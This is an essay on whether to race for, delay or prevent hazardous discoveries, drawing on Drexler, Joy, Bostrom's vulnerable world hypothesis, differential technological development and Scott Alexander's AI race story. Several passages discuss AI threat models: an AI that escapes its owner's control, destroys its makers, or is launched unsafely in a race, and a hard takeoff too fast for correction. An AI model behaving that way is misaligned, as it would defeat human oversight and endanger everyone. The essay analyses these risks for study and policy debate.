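# Whether to race for a hazardous discovery or try to prevent it

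## What the choice is and who faces it

Suppose a scientist believes that a device able to kill millions is possible, and that other people, some of them hostile or careless, could also work out how to make it. She can try to develop it first, so that her side has the device, or a defence against it, before an enemy has the device. But her work hastens the device's development, and her results may leak to the people she fears. Or she can refuse to work on it and urge her colleagues to refuse too. She then adds nothing to the danger herself, but if she is right that others can develop the device, someone else probably will, and she will have little say in what happens next.

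The dilemma arises for any hazardous technology, meaning one whose existence makes a catastrophe much more likely. The catastrophe might come from misuse, an accident, or the incentives the technology creates, as when two armed states each fear that the other will strike first.

Physicists faced this choice in the 1930s, when Leo Szilard and others began to fear a German fission bomb. Drexler, in *Engines of Creation* (1986), considered it for nanotechnology, the construction of materials and machines molecule by molecule, and argued that the democracies should lead the field and use their lead to proceed carefully. In 2000 Bill Joy, a cofounder of Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* for what he called relinquishment, which meant no longer developing the most dangerous technologies or pursuing some kinds of knowledge. The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that these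 developments were inevitable and that the right response was ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), proposed trying to change the order in which technologies arrive, a policy he named differential technological development.

### Discovery, development and use

Discovery is learning that a technology is possible and how to make it. Development is building it reliably and in quantity, and use is what its owners then do with it. An argument that holds for one of these stages often fails for another. Fear of an enemy's bomb can be a good reason to find out whether a bomb would work, but it is a much weaker reason to build a thousand of them, and no reason to drop one on a country that has no bomb programme. It is also a mistake to conclude that nobody can control development or use just because nobody can undo a discovery.

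The gap between the stages depends on the technology. As Drexler pointed out, nuclear weapons need certain isotopes of rare metals, and the reactors and weapons systems are large enough for inspectors to limit the size of a secret force. A government can therefore know the physics and still lack the bomb. He thought nanotechnology and AI would be harder to control. Biochemistry leads to nanotechnology, and ordinary computing to AI, in small steps that each bring a medical, military or economic benefit, with no natural place to stop. Dangerous replicators (machines that copy themselves) would also be microscopic, and AI software is intangible.

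It may still be possible to control a hazardous technology after its discovery. Bostrom imagined a case in which designs for destructive replicators are already on the internet, and a leading laboratory has just built the first assembler, a general-purpose molecular builder that could make them. It is then too late to prevent the discovery, and the remaining option is to keep assemblers from spreading, through temporary limits on their uses and thorough monitoring, until someone has deployed reliable countermeasures.

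### The options

Racing means speeding up one's own work to make a hazardous discovery before a rival does. Prevention means trying to stop anyone from making it, permanently or for a long time. Delay means postponing the discovery, with no promise of stopping it. For example, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research foundation, proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its researchers accept that people cannot stave off superintelligence, and want to slow it down so that the world is ready when it comes. The distinction between prevention and delay affects how one should judge a policy, since a ban that collapses after fifteen years has failed as prevention but may have done very well as delay.

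Bostrom proposes making technologies arrive in a safer order by slowing dangerous ones and speeding up protective ones. Another option is to let the work continue but restrict who learns the results, or at least the dangerous details. People can also prepare defences, such as vaccines, detectors or what Drexler called active shields, which are automated systems designed to protect without threatening anyone. The last option is to abstain and let others proceed.

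Proposals usually mix these approaches. Drexler's included some of almost all of them, along with what he called selective delay, which would hold back particular threats until people were ready for them. The mixture matters in arguments for or against "going first", because a country might seek a lead in order to hurry or in order to have time to go slowly.

### The same option in different hands

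Bostrom wrote that people have some power over the rate of technological development, but that how much "depends on how we define 'we'". Much of the disagreement between these authors comes from whom they mean by "we". Drexler meant the democracies, which faced the Soviet Union. Joy mostly meant the whole species, which would have to agree on what to give up.

A single researcher can abstain, keep her results to herself, warn people, or join a project, but she cannot prevent much. Drexler dismissed personal restraint because most people already refrain, since most are not researchers, and in a diverse world others will carry the work forward. His argument is fair when the field is crowded, but less so when one person is far ahead. If she would finish in two years and the next group in five, her refusal delays the discovery by three years. If the next group is only two months behind her, she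 delays it by two months and gives up whatever influence she would have had over the result. That influence may be small, since the employer or government that pays for a discovery usually decides how to use it.

A laboratory can set its own pace, seal off dangerous experiments and choose what to publish. If it is far ahead of its rivals, it can give up some of its lead to take precautions, but if it is behind, stopping may change only who finishes first.

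The case against stopping alone is stronger for a state. Drexler argued that a popular movement can halt research only where the people hold power, so even at its most successful it would hand the lead to a more repressive state. He thought unilateral nuclear disarmament made some sense, because nuclear weapons cannot occupy territory or rule people, and a disarmed population could still resist. He thought such resistance would be impossible against nanotechnology and AI, because an aggressor could use them to seize and govern a country, or to exterminate its people.

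The argument for racing assumes that the rival will press on and can succeed without help. Joy's counterexample is the United States, which gave up developing biological weapons unilaterally and without preconditions. The conventions of 1972 and 1993 later extended the renunciation of biological and chemical weapons to other countries. By his account, the United States stopped because these weapons take enormous effort to create but are then easy to copy, so the country that developed them would be arming rogue states and terrorists. A state deciding whether to stop alone therefore has to consider whether its research mainly protects it from rivals or teaches them. The answer could well differ between a weapon that needs a large industrial plant and one that anybody can make from a recipe.

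Drexler rejected an all-out race as well as unilateral restraint. He thought a breakthrough would involve too many people for too many years to stay secret, and that the Soviet leadership, fearing a decisive weapon, might attack while it still could. He also did not trust a balance of power. A country could once lag by several years and keep a rough military balance, but with replicators or advanced AI a lag of one day might be fatal. Joint development with the Soviets would give both sides the same technology, but either side could still win by striking first.

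He recommended a lead "comfortable enough for us to proceed with caution", because he thought a country afraid of losing might panic. The leaders would work in sealed laboratories, build deliberately limited assemblers and keep the details secret. They would use the time this gave them to build active shields. Meanwhile, they would run their institutions as openly as the work allowed and invite Soviet participation, to look as unthreatening as possible.

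In this plan, the lead that lets the democracies slow down would also alarm an opponent. Drexler offered only his judgement that strong democracies which left other governments' territory alone would "presumably" not be attacked. Joy thought the shields would themselves be extremely dangerous, because nothing could guarantee that a system able to hunt down replicators throughout the biosphere would not attack the biosphere, much as an immune system can attack the body.

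Only states acting together can attempt full prevention, and the dispute over whether it would work is largely about verification. Drexler thought a worldwide ban almost impossible to enforce, because some laboratory, or eventually some hacker in a basement, might be close to a breakthrough without anyone knowing. Joy thought verification would be difficult but possible. He wanted inspections like those for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale, along with new protections for companies' intellectual property and a code of conduct requiring scientists to refuse dangerous work and report it. He conceded that people would resist the loss of privacy. Kurzweil believed the technologies were inevitable and would have thought the effort misdirected, but even an inevitable technology can arrive decades earlier or later.

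Bostrom raised a different difficulty, that some states will hold out. Even if everyone would be better off with a treaty that everyone joined, strategic bargaining could make it infeasible to buy off all the irresponsible parties. If inaction would probably mean the end of humanity, he thought a coalition should be ready to use the minimum necessary force against a country that refused to regulate, once persuasion had failed. Drexler had considered global suppression by force and called it hardly a safe policy, because one power would have to conquer rivals armed with nuclear weapons, and the world would then have to trust the conqueror to suppress its own research and keep watch everywhere without end. These positions are closer than they look, since Drexler was objecting to permanent suppression of a whole field and Bostrom was defending temporary action to hold a technology back until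 defences exist, though a state facing such force might not see much difference.

### Changing the order of arrival

The case for differential technological development starts from the difficulty of enforcing bans. Bostrom argued that in a world of many autonomous powers and limited surveillance, a ban on a technology that needs neither rare materials nor large factories is unlikely to be completely effective. A few factories that keep making ozone-destroying chemicals do limited harm, but a single breach of a ban on destructive machines that replicate in the wild could be fatal to humanity. People can still affect how fast different technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. The principle is therefore to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. In biotechnology, this means developing vaccines, antiviral drugs,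 protective gear and sensors first, and delaying biological weapons as long as possible.

Deciding which technologies are protective is difficult. Michael Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) collects cases on which well-informed people disagree. The ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack is a means of devastating another country, but its purpose is to deter anyone from starting a nuclear war. A missile shield can defend a country, but a country that no longer fears retaliation may be readier to strike first, and its rival may act rashly before the shield is finished. Brain-computer interfaces might help people keep up with advanced AI, or might give companies and governments power over individuals. Some people see geoengineering as a remedy for climate change, and others as a way for a single actor to disrupt the Indian monsoon. Even a vaccine can help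 an attacker who denies it to the other side, though Nielsen thinks vaccines are clearly protective on balance. In his experience, people who disagree about a case often each think the answer is obvious.

Bostrom's 2002 list no longer looks like a set of easy cases. It includes surveillance, which many people regard as a tool of tyranny, and superintelligence. He included superintelligence on the grounds that people will have to face its dangers eventually, and that having it early would shorten the gap between dangerous nanotechnology and adequate defences. Nielsen replies that if superintelligence helps attackers more than defenders, it makes that gap worse. He also suspects that the sorting follows fashion, since more people in 2002 were publicly worried about nanotechnology than about AI. He recommends that independent assessors from diverse backgrounds regularly re-examine whether a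 line of work is protective. This seems right, because whether most of his examples are protective depends on who holds the technology and how rivals react, and both can change after the research is under way.

The definition is also somewhat loose. In 2002 Bostrom wrote of slowing the "implementation" of dangerous technologies. In a 2019 paper that compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, he wrote of slowing their "development". Slowing implementation is compatible with letting scientists learn everything and restraining what engineers build, while slowing development is much stricter.

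Nielsen also thinks Bostrom dismisses bans too quickly. An imperfect ban can still be useful, just as house locks are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. He suggests that public opposition to nuclear power worked this way, by raising the cost of exploring certain reactor technologies until, in practice, nobody developed them. Imperfect protection is less reassuring when a single breach would be fatal. But even then, a ban that holds for ten years is very valuable if the defence will be ready in eight.

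### State risk and step risk

Whether delay is good depends on which dangers people face while they wait. A state risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a given condition. Suppose each year without some protective technology carries a 0.2% chance of catastrophe from, for example, nuclear war or a natural pandemic. If the technology takes fifty years to arrive, the total risk over the wait is 1 − 0.998^50, or about 9.5%. If it takes twenty-five years, the risk is about 4.9%. State risks are a reason to move faster, because leaving the dangerous condition sooner means fewer years of exposure.

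A step risk is a risk people face once, when they go through a transition, and waiting alone doesn't change it. Suppose the first use of a new technology carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, and the danger is over if that use goes well. If nobody prepares, the chance is 10% whether the first use is next year or in fifty years. Preparation might reduce it a lot, however. If ten years of safety research would lower the chance to 6%, that is a reason to wait ten years.

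Often both state risk and transition risk are present, and the better choice depends on their sizes. With a state risk of 0.2% a year, waiting ten years for the safer transition gives a total risk of about 7.9%, compared with 10% from going ahead at once. With a state risk of 0.5% a year, the total is about 10.6%, so waiting is slightly worse.

Bostrom later applied the distinction to AI in his book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to part of the book, he judged the state risks of the world before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk of AI itself, and this was a large part of why he thought rapid progress in computer hardware undesirable. The guide also includes a reply from Kenzi Amodei, based on the absence of visible alien civilisations. Astronomers can detect something like 10^22 stars, and none shows signs of a civilisation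 that has spread through space, so some step between a star and such a civilisation must be extraordinarily hard. If that step lies in our future, we will probably fail at it. An AI that takes over and colonises the universe is unlikely to be the cause, because we would see it as easily as we would see its makers. Amodei concluded that dangers arriving before AI deserve more weight, which would raise the estimated state risk and strengthen the case for speed.

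The argument is ingenious, but it depends heavily on where the hard step is. If the hard step was the origin of life, we are past it, and the empty sky is no evidence about the coming century. As one of the guide's readers objected, an AI could also destroy its makers and then not spread into space, in which case the empty sky would not be evidence against AI risk.

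## Thought experiments about dangerous discoveries

Nobody knows how large the risks of racing or prevention are, so writers on dangerous discoveries often invent a case in which they can decide how dangerous the discovery is, who can make it and who wants it. An invented case can show that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions hold for any real technology. Small changes to the assumptions often reverse the conclusion.

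### The urn and easy nukes

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to pulling balls out of an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are mixed blessings or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has drawn no black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than caution. Balls cannot be put back, so if the urn holds a black ball and research continues, somebody will eventually draw it.

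That conclusion assumes that the draws are blind and continue indefinitely. Suppose one ball in a thousand is black. The chance of having drawn at least one is 63% after a thousand draws and over 99% after five thousand. If black balls were rarer, the chance would still approach certainty, but more slowly. It would not do so if researchers could tell a ball's colour before drawing it and all of them left the black ones alone.

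To show what a black ball might look like, Bostrom changes one fact in the history of physics. In September 1933 Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of useful atomic energy as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom supposes instead that a bomb needs only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery arranged in a particular way, and that Szilard realises this.

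Szilard wants his colleagues to stop publishing, but few will listen unless he tells them why, which would spread the secret. Suppose he persuades President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories. The government cannot explain the ban without revealing the secret, so idle physicists speculate about it, and some work it out. One of them tells friends to impress them, or publishes the method because he opposes the ban, and scientists abroad discover it independently. The government could try to confiscate the ingredients, but metal is everywhere and pieces of glass would remain scattered about for years. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, nihilists and extortionists destroy many cities, and the survivors live without glass or electricity, under constant surveillance and the threat of execution on the spot. In the pessimistic scenario, factions fight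 nuclear civil wars until nobody can build a bomb.

In this story, a nuclear bomb can be made from cheap, common ingredients. Racing to build it first is therefore useless, because any inventive physics student could soon build one too, and secrecy and bans can only delay that. If a bomb needs enriched uranium instead, only a state can build one, inspectors have something to look for, and the first state to succeed can expect to be the only one with the weapon for a while, as the United States was for four years.

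In one of Bostrom's variations on the story, five semi-skilled people must work for a year to make one bulky device of a few kilotons, and most cities would probably escape destruction. In another, the same five people could instead make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, and he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years. Whether civilisation survives therefore depends on both how easy the weapon is to make and how much one use destroys.

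The danger of a discovery also depends on how many people would use it. Bostrom calls those who would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer badly for it the "apocalyptic residual", and he finds it plausible that they number more than one in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide. Reducing that number would not reduce the risk in proportion. If nobody knows how many willing attackers it would take to devastate civilisation, and the number is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range between 1 and 100,000, then 8,000 willing and able attackers create about a 78% chance of devastation. With 4,000 the chance is still about 72%, so halving the attackers removes less than a tenth of the risk. Bostrom estimates that halving them would reduce it by 5% or 10%.

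### What Bostrom claims

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means a disaster at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world economic output for over a decade. In the default condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everybody condemns, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when national security is at stake, and people's motives vary widely, with many acting out of self-interest and a few wanting destruction.

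The hypothesis is conditional, so a vulnerable world could still survive by changing one of these features. Bostrom thinks that halting all technological development is unrealistic and would itself be an existential catastrophe, because it would mean permanent stagnation. He thinks changing people's motives would help only partially, which leaves much stronger policing and global governance. He illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag that films and records them continuously, software flags suspicious behaviour, and officers intervene. It would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

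A surveillance system would let discoveries happen but stop people from using them, and Bostrom thinks it would make continued research safe against most vulnerabilities. It would have to exist beforehand because it takes years to build, while a biology laboratory might publish a result one week and a blogger might explain how to kill millions with it the next. He suggests states could develop the capacity and leave it mostly unused, though he grants that this creates a risk of totalitarianism even if nobody intends to switch it on.

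Bostrom argues that it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that the hypothesis is false, but he does not argue that it is true. He says the possibility of a black ball is one reason in favour of surveillance and world government, to be weighed against others that he mostly does not discuss. He does not judge whether these measures would be desirable overall.

### Danger without easy weapons

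Bostrom classifies easy nukes as a Type-1 vulnerability, in which too many people can cause mass destruction. His other types also involve catastrophe, but they differ in who causes it and why.

In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors have an incentive to do something devastating. During the Cold War, submarines helped keep the peace because neither superpower could expect to destroy all the other's missiles in a surprise attack. Bostrom imagines that submarines are easy to track, that one nuclear explosion destroys other warheads over a wide area, and that nobody can detect a launch in time to respond. Each side would then fear that the other will strike first, and in a crisis both would have a reason to act quickly. This could happen with only two nuclear states, and perfect policing inside each of them would not help. The incentive to strike first would mostly disappear if submarines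 could hide again, and it would be much weaker if the two states were as friendly as Finland and Sweden.

A Type-2b vulnerability does not require a powerful actor. Suppose the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, so that the world faced 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of 3, with fossil fuels cheaper and geoengineering impossible. Each person who burned fuel would do almost no harm, but together they would ruin civilisation. Bostrom guesses that a private gain of less than 1% of annual income might be enough to tempt half the world into such behaviour. Doubling the share of income people would sacrifice, from 1% to 2%, would prevent disaster only if the gain fell between those figures. Who makes the discovery first hardly matters here, since the harm comes from everybody's use of it.

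In a Type-0 vulnerability, a discovery causes disaster by accident. In 1942 Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might start a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the sea. Calculations indicated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 confirmed them. But in 1954 the Castle Bravo test yielded 15 megatons. Its scientists had predicted 6, or 8 at most, because they wrongly assumed that the lithium-7 in the bomb would contribute nothing. If the air had been able to sustain a reaction and scientists had missed this through a similar mistake, the 1945 test would have ended all life on Earth.

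Bostrom then supposes that the scientists had found a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere and needed ten more years to settle the matter. They would have wanted everyone to wait, but they might have tested anyway for fear that Hitler would not wait. He counts this as Type-2a because the disaster comes from rivalry. He counts a case as Type-0 only if the people in charge would have gone ahead even if they had all been cooperating, as with a particle-physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the planet into strange matter. He adds in a note that a race to build superintelligence could put the leading developer in the same position as the bomb scientists, having to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing the lead to somebody more reckless.

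Whether the 1% is worth accepting depends mainly on how soon the rival would test a bomb. The atmosphere either can burn or cannot, so the first test exposes everyone to the same danger no matter who carries it out. If Germany was sure to test a bomb soon, American restraint would have removed almost none of the risk and given Hitler a monopoly. If Germany was far from having a bomb, the United States could have avoided the risk for as long as it held back, and the ten years of study could have settled whether the atmosphere would burn.

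### Objections to the urn

Bostrom accepts that scientists do not draw balls from the urn blindly. He suggests that the balls have textures that hint at their colour, that elastic bands tie some of them together, and that a crowd of prospectors is grabbing at them. Without such hints, he says, differential technological development would make no sense. The danger of laser isotope separation, a cheaper way of enriching uranium, can be partly guessed in advance, and he thinks people should not work on it.

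*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that people can foresee such dangers far in advance. If nuclear war kills billions of people, quantum mechanics will have turned out to be a black ball, though no one would have predicted that when the theory was developed. Acting on a correct guess is also difficult. A ban on laser enrichment would probably stop companies that want fuel for power stations before it stopped North Korea.

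The essay mainly argues that one draw can change the colour of another. A good enough vaccine, drawn early, makes a terrible pathogen manageable. Its simplest example is an urn with one black ball and one white ball, the antidote. A civilisation that draws them one at a time has an even chance of drawing the black ball first and being destroyed, while one that draws both together is safe. On this view, having more researchers work at once reduces the risk, and faster research shortens the wait for a late antidote.

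This argument assumes that every black ball has an antidote and that the antidote works as soon as someone invents it. The essay assumes that a world with every possible technology would be safe, which implies that antidotes exist. It also considers them almost certain because it estimates that at most about one ball in 500 million is black. But however many useful inventions there are, it is possible that none would stop a bomb made of glass and a battery. Bostrom allows that adequate protection against some weapons, perhaps including nuclear ones, may be impossible, which would leave the world permanently vulnerable. Even a vaccine has to be manufactured and delivered after it is invented, and the pathogen is available in the meantime.

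That interval carries a state risk, and how much speed helps depends on how dangerous each year is. When the yearly risk is small, halving the wait roughly halves the total risk. If the yearly risk is 50%, cutting the wait from ten years to five lowers the total only from 99.9% to 97%. Easy nukes look more like this second case. Speeding up the antidote alone would do better than speeding up everything. The essay raises no objection to individuals choosing their work this way, but it expresses doubt that governments would pick the right technologies.

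The essay also argues that Bostrom's remedy could itself cause the catastrophe. States have come closest to killing on the scale he describes. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10% of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge executed nearly 20% of their own. A world government with total surveillance would have reasons to crush dissent, block inventions that threatened its power, and look for new weapons. Bostrom can answer that several independent bodies might have to approve any use of the system, and that a careful project begun in quiet times might forestall a worse one begun in a panic. He can also point out that he never called the remedy desirable overall, but this doesn't fully answer the objection, which concerns the risk the remedy is supposed to reduce. He concedes in a note that stronger policing or governance could increase vulnerability, and neither side has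 a good way to estimate whether this increase would outweigh the reduction.

In his blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) asked for evidence that small groups are becoming more dangerous, since he had seen no data series showing such a trend for guns, germs, computer hacking or anything else. He quotes Anders Sandberg, who found that an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar, that heavier weapons need large support teams, and that damage by small actors shows no strong trend. Hanson also worries that extreme, unlikely scenarios will lead to bad policy, just as hard cases are said to make bad law, particularly when one can imagine equally extreme scenarios in which government is the danger.

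The lack of a trend is evidence against the idea that destruction gets steadily easier, but only weak evidence against a sudden discovery like easy nukes. In that scenario, a graph of the damage one person could do would have looked flat until Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom could make this reply, but if a flat trend is no comfort, it is hard to say what evidence would be. The case for expensive precautions then rests largely on how plausible one finds the scenario.

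Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, agrees that Bostrom's hypothesis is not testable in the usual sense. He contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that people are extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even without stronger policing or governance. He regards the two hypotheses as ends of a continuum rather than exact opposites. For example, a technology certain to kill a fifth of humanity and spare the rest would make Bostrom's hypothesis true without making Nielsen's false.

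Nielsen thinks most people who work on advanced technology assume a friendly world without arguing for it. He assumed this himself for most of his life, but now doubts that the open, aggressive pursuit of basic science should continue forever. One of his reasons is that the difficulty of making nuclear weapons depends little on the energy they release. Electricity with the energy of a one-kiloton explosion would cost about $50,000 at ordinary wholesale prices. The expense of a nuclear weapon comes from the process of making it, and nobody in 1933 could have ruled out an easier process.

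Nielsen also describes a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one, but magnesium can burn in it. Once the inhabitants know enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and an intense spark, one of them could set the planet alight. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations. The example assumes that nothing in nature produces the right spark. If lightning could, flammable sands would have burned long ago, so the sands' survival would be good evidence of safety. Nielsen's point is that long survival shows that no disaster has happened by chance, but scientists search much more efficiently than chance does.

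### A careful discoverer and a careless one

In *Should AI Be Open?*, Scott Alexander (2015) imagined a race to build AI between Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral. He was responding to the founding of OpenAI, whose founders then planned to make their work freely available. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity, and will test hers for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral only wants to finish first. If Dr. Good wins, her AI protects human values, and if Dr. Amoral wins, his probably ends the human race. Dr. Amoral has the advantage because testing takes time, and if Dr. Good publishes her designs, he can download them and switch the AI on.

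The story is an argument for secrecy and for wanting the careful side to lead, but it is a weaker argument for racing than it first appears. If testing takes three years, Dr. Good must have a working design more than three years before Dr. Amoral, so she would still lose if she made the discovery only two years earlier.

Alexander states two assumptions behind his argument. The first is a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from well below human ability to far above it too quickly for anyone to correct mistakes. The second is that such an AI will be very hard to control without preparation. If progress is slow and control is easy, he expects many AIs of roughly equal ability, which people can adjust gradually. The main worry is then who owns them, and OpenAI's plan makes more sense. If takeoff is fast but the AI obeys whoever has it, he still thinks secrecy is right, but now because a villain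 might use the research.

The two characters matter as much as these assumptions. Alexander tells the reader which doctor is careful, but real laboratories have to judge themselves, and each can see itself as Dr. Good and its competitors as Dr. Amoral. All of them then have a reason to hurry, which leaves less time for the testing that made Dr. Good worth supporting. Alexander feared something similar in 2015, when people in the field described competition so intense that he doubted anyone could keep up and remain careful. His story also leaves out government. A regulator that could make both doctors test their systems would remove most of Dr. Amoral's advantage.

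Alexander's essay opens with another invented history, in which the elites of 1920 fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb. They develop a bomb that anyone can build from the parts of a Model T engine, and post instructions to every household. Any mistake in assembly destroys half the planet, and within a week the whole planet is gone. The story resembles easy nukes, except that nobody needs to be malicious. Its case against openness depends on the size of the accident. If a mistake destroyed only the workbench, a reader would have to weigh the dangers of a monopoly against those of an armed population, and the choice would be much less obvious.

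### A discovery with no good use

At a conference on human-level AI in Prague, an audience member asked a panel what a scientist should do after creating an artificial general intelligence (a system as capable as a person in every area) that is evil or useful only for harm. The scientist has already made the discovery, so the question is whether to publish it. Futurism's *Should Evil AI Research Be Published?* reports the panel's answers.

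Hava Siegelmann, a programme manager at DARPA, the American defence research agency, said the scientist should publish at once. She believes no technology is evil in itself, and that other people might find good uses for it. The questioner then added that no good could ever come of the system. Irakli Beridze, who heads a United Nations centre for AI and robotics, said not to publish, and so did Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. The author Alexey Turchin compared the system to a grenade, which one might entrust to a trained soldier but not to a small child, and wanted dangerous algorithms left in the most trustworthy hands. Tak Lo, an investor, offered to buy the system, probably as a joke.

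The added stipulation that the system can only do harm settles most of the question, because it rules out Siegelmann's reason for publishing, which was that good might come of it. The stipulation also makes Turchin's answer harder to follow, since a trustworthy owner has no obvious use for such a system, except perhaps to threaten people with it. If the system had had some benefits, or if studying it would have helped people build defences, the panel would have had a real disagreement.

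The question also leaves out what other researchers are doing. A scientist might decide to publish the algorithm because she thinks somebody else will find it soon. Bostrom replies to a similar excuse for developing dangerous technologies that a scientist whose work doesn't affect when a discovery arrives is wasting her time and should stop for that reason. If her work does make the discovery arrive sooner, even a month may matter while people are preparing defences. A secret is also harder to keep when several people know it. If ten researchers each independently have a 10% chance of deciding to publish, the chance that at least one does is about 65%.

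### What the stories usually assume

Most of these stories share some assumptions, and anyone who applies a story's conclusion to a real technology needs to check whether those assumptions hold for it.

- There is a single moment of discovery. Szilard goes out for a walk and comes back knowing how to make a bomb. If knowledge builds up over years in many laboratories, it is less clear what one would have to reach first, or what a ban would have to suppress. People may also get more warning.

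- The discoverer knows the hazard. Szilard and Dr. Good both understand what they are dealing with. In the particle-physics accident nobody does, so nobody has a reason to hold back. When experts disagree, the ones who see no danger are the likeliest to continue.

- The device obeys its owner. The glass-and-battery bomb goes off where its maker wants it to. Dr. Amoral's AI does not obey him, and finishing first only means that he causes the disaster himself.

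- There is an identified rival who will not stop. The bomb scientists fear Hitler, and Dr. Good has Dr. Amoral. If the rival has no serious project, or started one only because he saw hers, racing may create the danger it was meant to avert.

- The discovery has little benefit apart from the weapon. Nobody loses much by giving up easy nukes. A technology that also cures diseases or makes people rich is costly to forgo, so more people will want to break a ban, and those who support one have to show that the danger outweighs the benefits.

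## Whether a discovery can be prevented or only delayed

People who race for a dangerous discovery usually believe, as Kurzweil did, that it will come whatever they do. Their argument has four steps:

1. The technology is possible.
2. If a technology is possible, someone will eventually discover it.
3. So if I abstain, someone else will make the discovery.
4. So my abstaining changes nothing.

Even if someone will eventually make a discovery, delaying it could reduce the risk, because a defence may be ready by then. Suppose that once people know how to make a certain weapon, each year carries a 1% chance of catastrophe until a defence is ready in 2060. If the discovery comes in 2035, the total risk is about 22%. If it is delayed until 2050, the risk is a little under 10%.

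This example assumes that the arrival of the defence doesn't depend on when the weapon appears. If nobody can start on a defence before seeing the weapon, delaying the weapon by fifteen years also delays the defence by fifteen years, and the period of exposure is just as long. Even then, people get fifteen more years before that period begins.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) noticed the same reasoning among people who worry about AI, that "if stalling AI can't be forever, then it's essentially zero time". She calls this a bad mental habit, since real-world outcomes often depend on finite quantities.

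### The technological completion conjecture

The second premise is close to Bostrom's technological completion conjecture. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) states that if scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease, people will obtain all the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could give them. A civilisation that collapsed or gave up research would not be a counterexample, because it would not meet the condition.

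The conjecture concerns capabilities, such as flight, rather than particular devices. If a government closes one route to a capability, people may reach it by another. The closed route may also get easier. Bostrom suggests that as instruments and general understanding improve, even a tiny effort will eventually be enough to develop something everyone had neglected.

He says the conjecture could be false in two ways. A capability might be physically possible but so difficult that no amount of work would achieve it. Or people might be able to develop a capability but never do so, even though research continues. A permanent, successful ban would be an example of the second, so anyone who cites the conjecture to prove that such a ban is impossible is assuming their conclusion.

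Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, points out that the conjecture is false if it means that people will build everything possible. The number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, while time and resources are finite, so there must be fairly simple machines that nobody will ever build. He thinks the interesting version is that an advanced civilisation could obtain any significant capability if it wanted to. That is more plausible, but it no longer implies that anyone will make a particular weapon. Sandberg worries, though, that it may be enough for one person or a small group to want one.

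Neither version of the conjecture includes a date by which a discovery will be made. Charles Babbage conceived a mechanical calculating machine in the 1820s, and engineers had built most of it by 1991, though Sandberg notes that the machining of Babbage's day could probably have produced it. The case fits the conjecture despite a delay of more than a century and a half.

### Discoveries made twice, and discoveries made late

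Simultaneous discoveries are the main evidence that stopping one researcher often delays a discovery only briefly. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and natural selection. Robert Merton argued in 1961 that multiple discoveries are the normal pattern in science. He thought many discoveries that seem to have been made by one person would have been made by several if the others had not stopped working on learning that someone had finished first.

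Lists of simultaneous discoveries are good evidence that individual scientists are often replaceable, but the discoveries on them were sometimes made years apart. Newton worked out his calculus about ten years before Leibniz did, and Darwin had the idea of natural selection about twenty years before Wallace. If either discovery had been hazardous, a delay that long would have been well worth having. The lists also leave out discoveries that have long been possible but that nobody has made. And most of the people on the lists were trying to succeed and were free to publish, so their record is a poor guide to what happens when a field has agreed to hold back.

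Inventions that came late, however, suggest that economic demand does not reliably bring possible technologies into existence. Grace's best example is penicillin. People had noticed effects like that of mould on bacteria for thousands of years before Alexander Fleming did in 1928. Yet nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, at a time when bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

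Grace also lists valuable technologies that people have slowed on purpose. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Researchers on recombinant DNA organised their own moratorium, followed by guidelines that ruled out certain experiments. Hardly any country pursues human cloning or the genetic modification of babies, even though no explicit agreement binds every country and some might gain a competitive advantage. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes a similar point about housing, medicines and nuclear power, which it says regulators have held back far too much.

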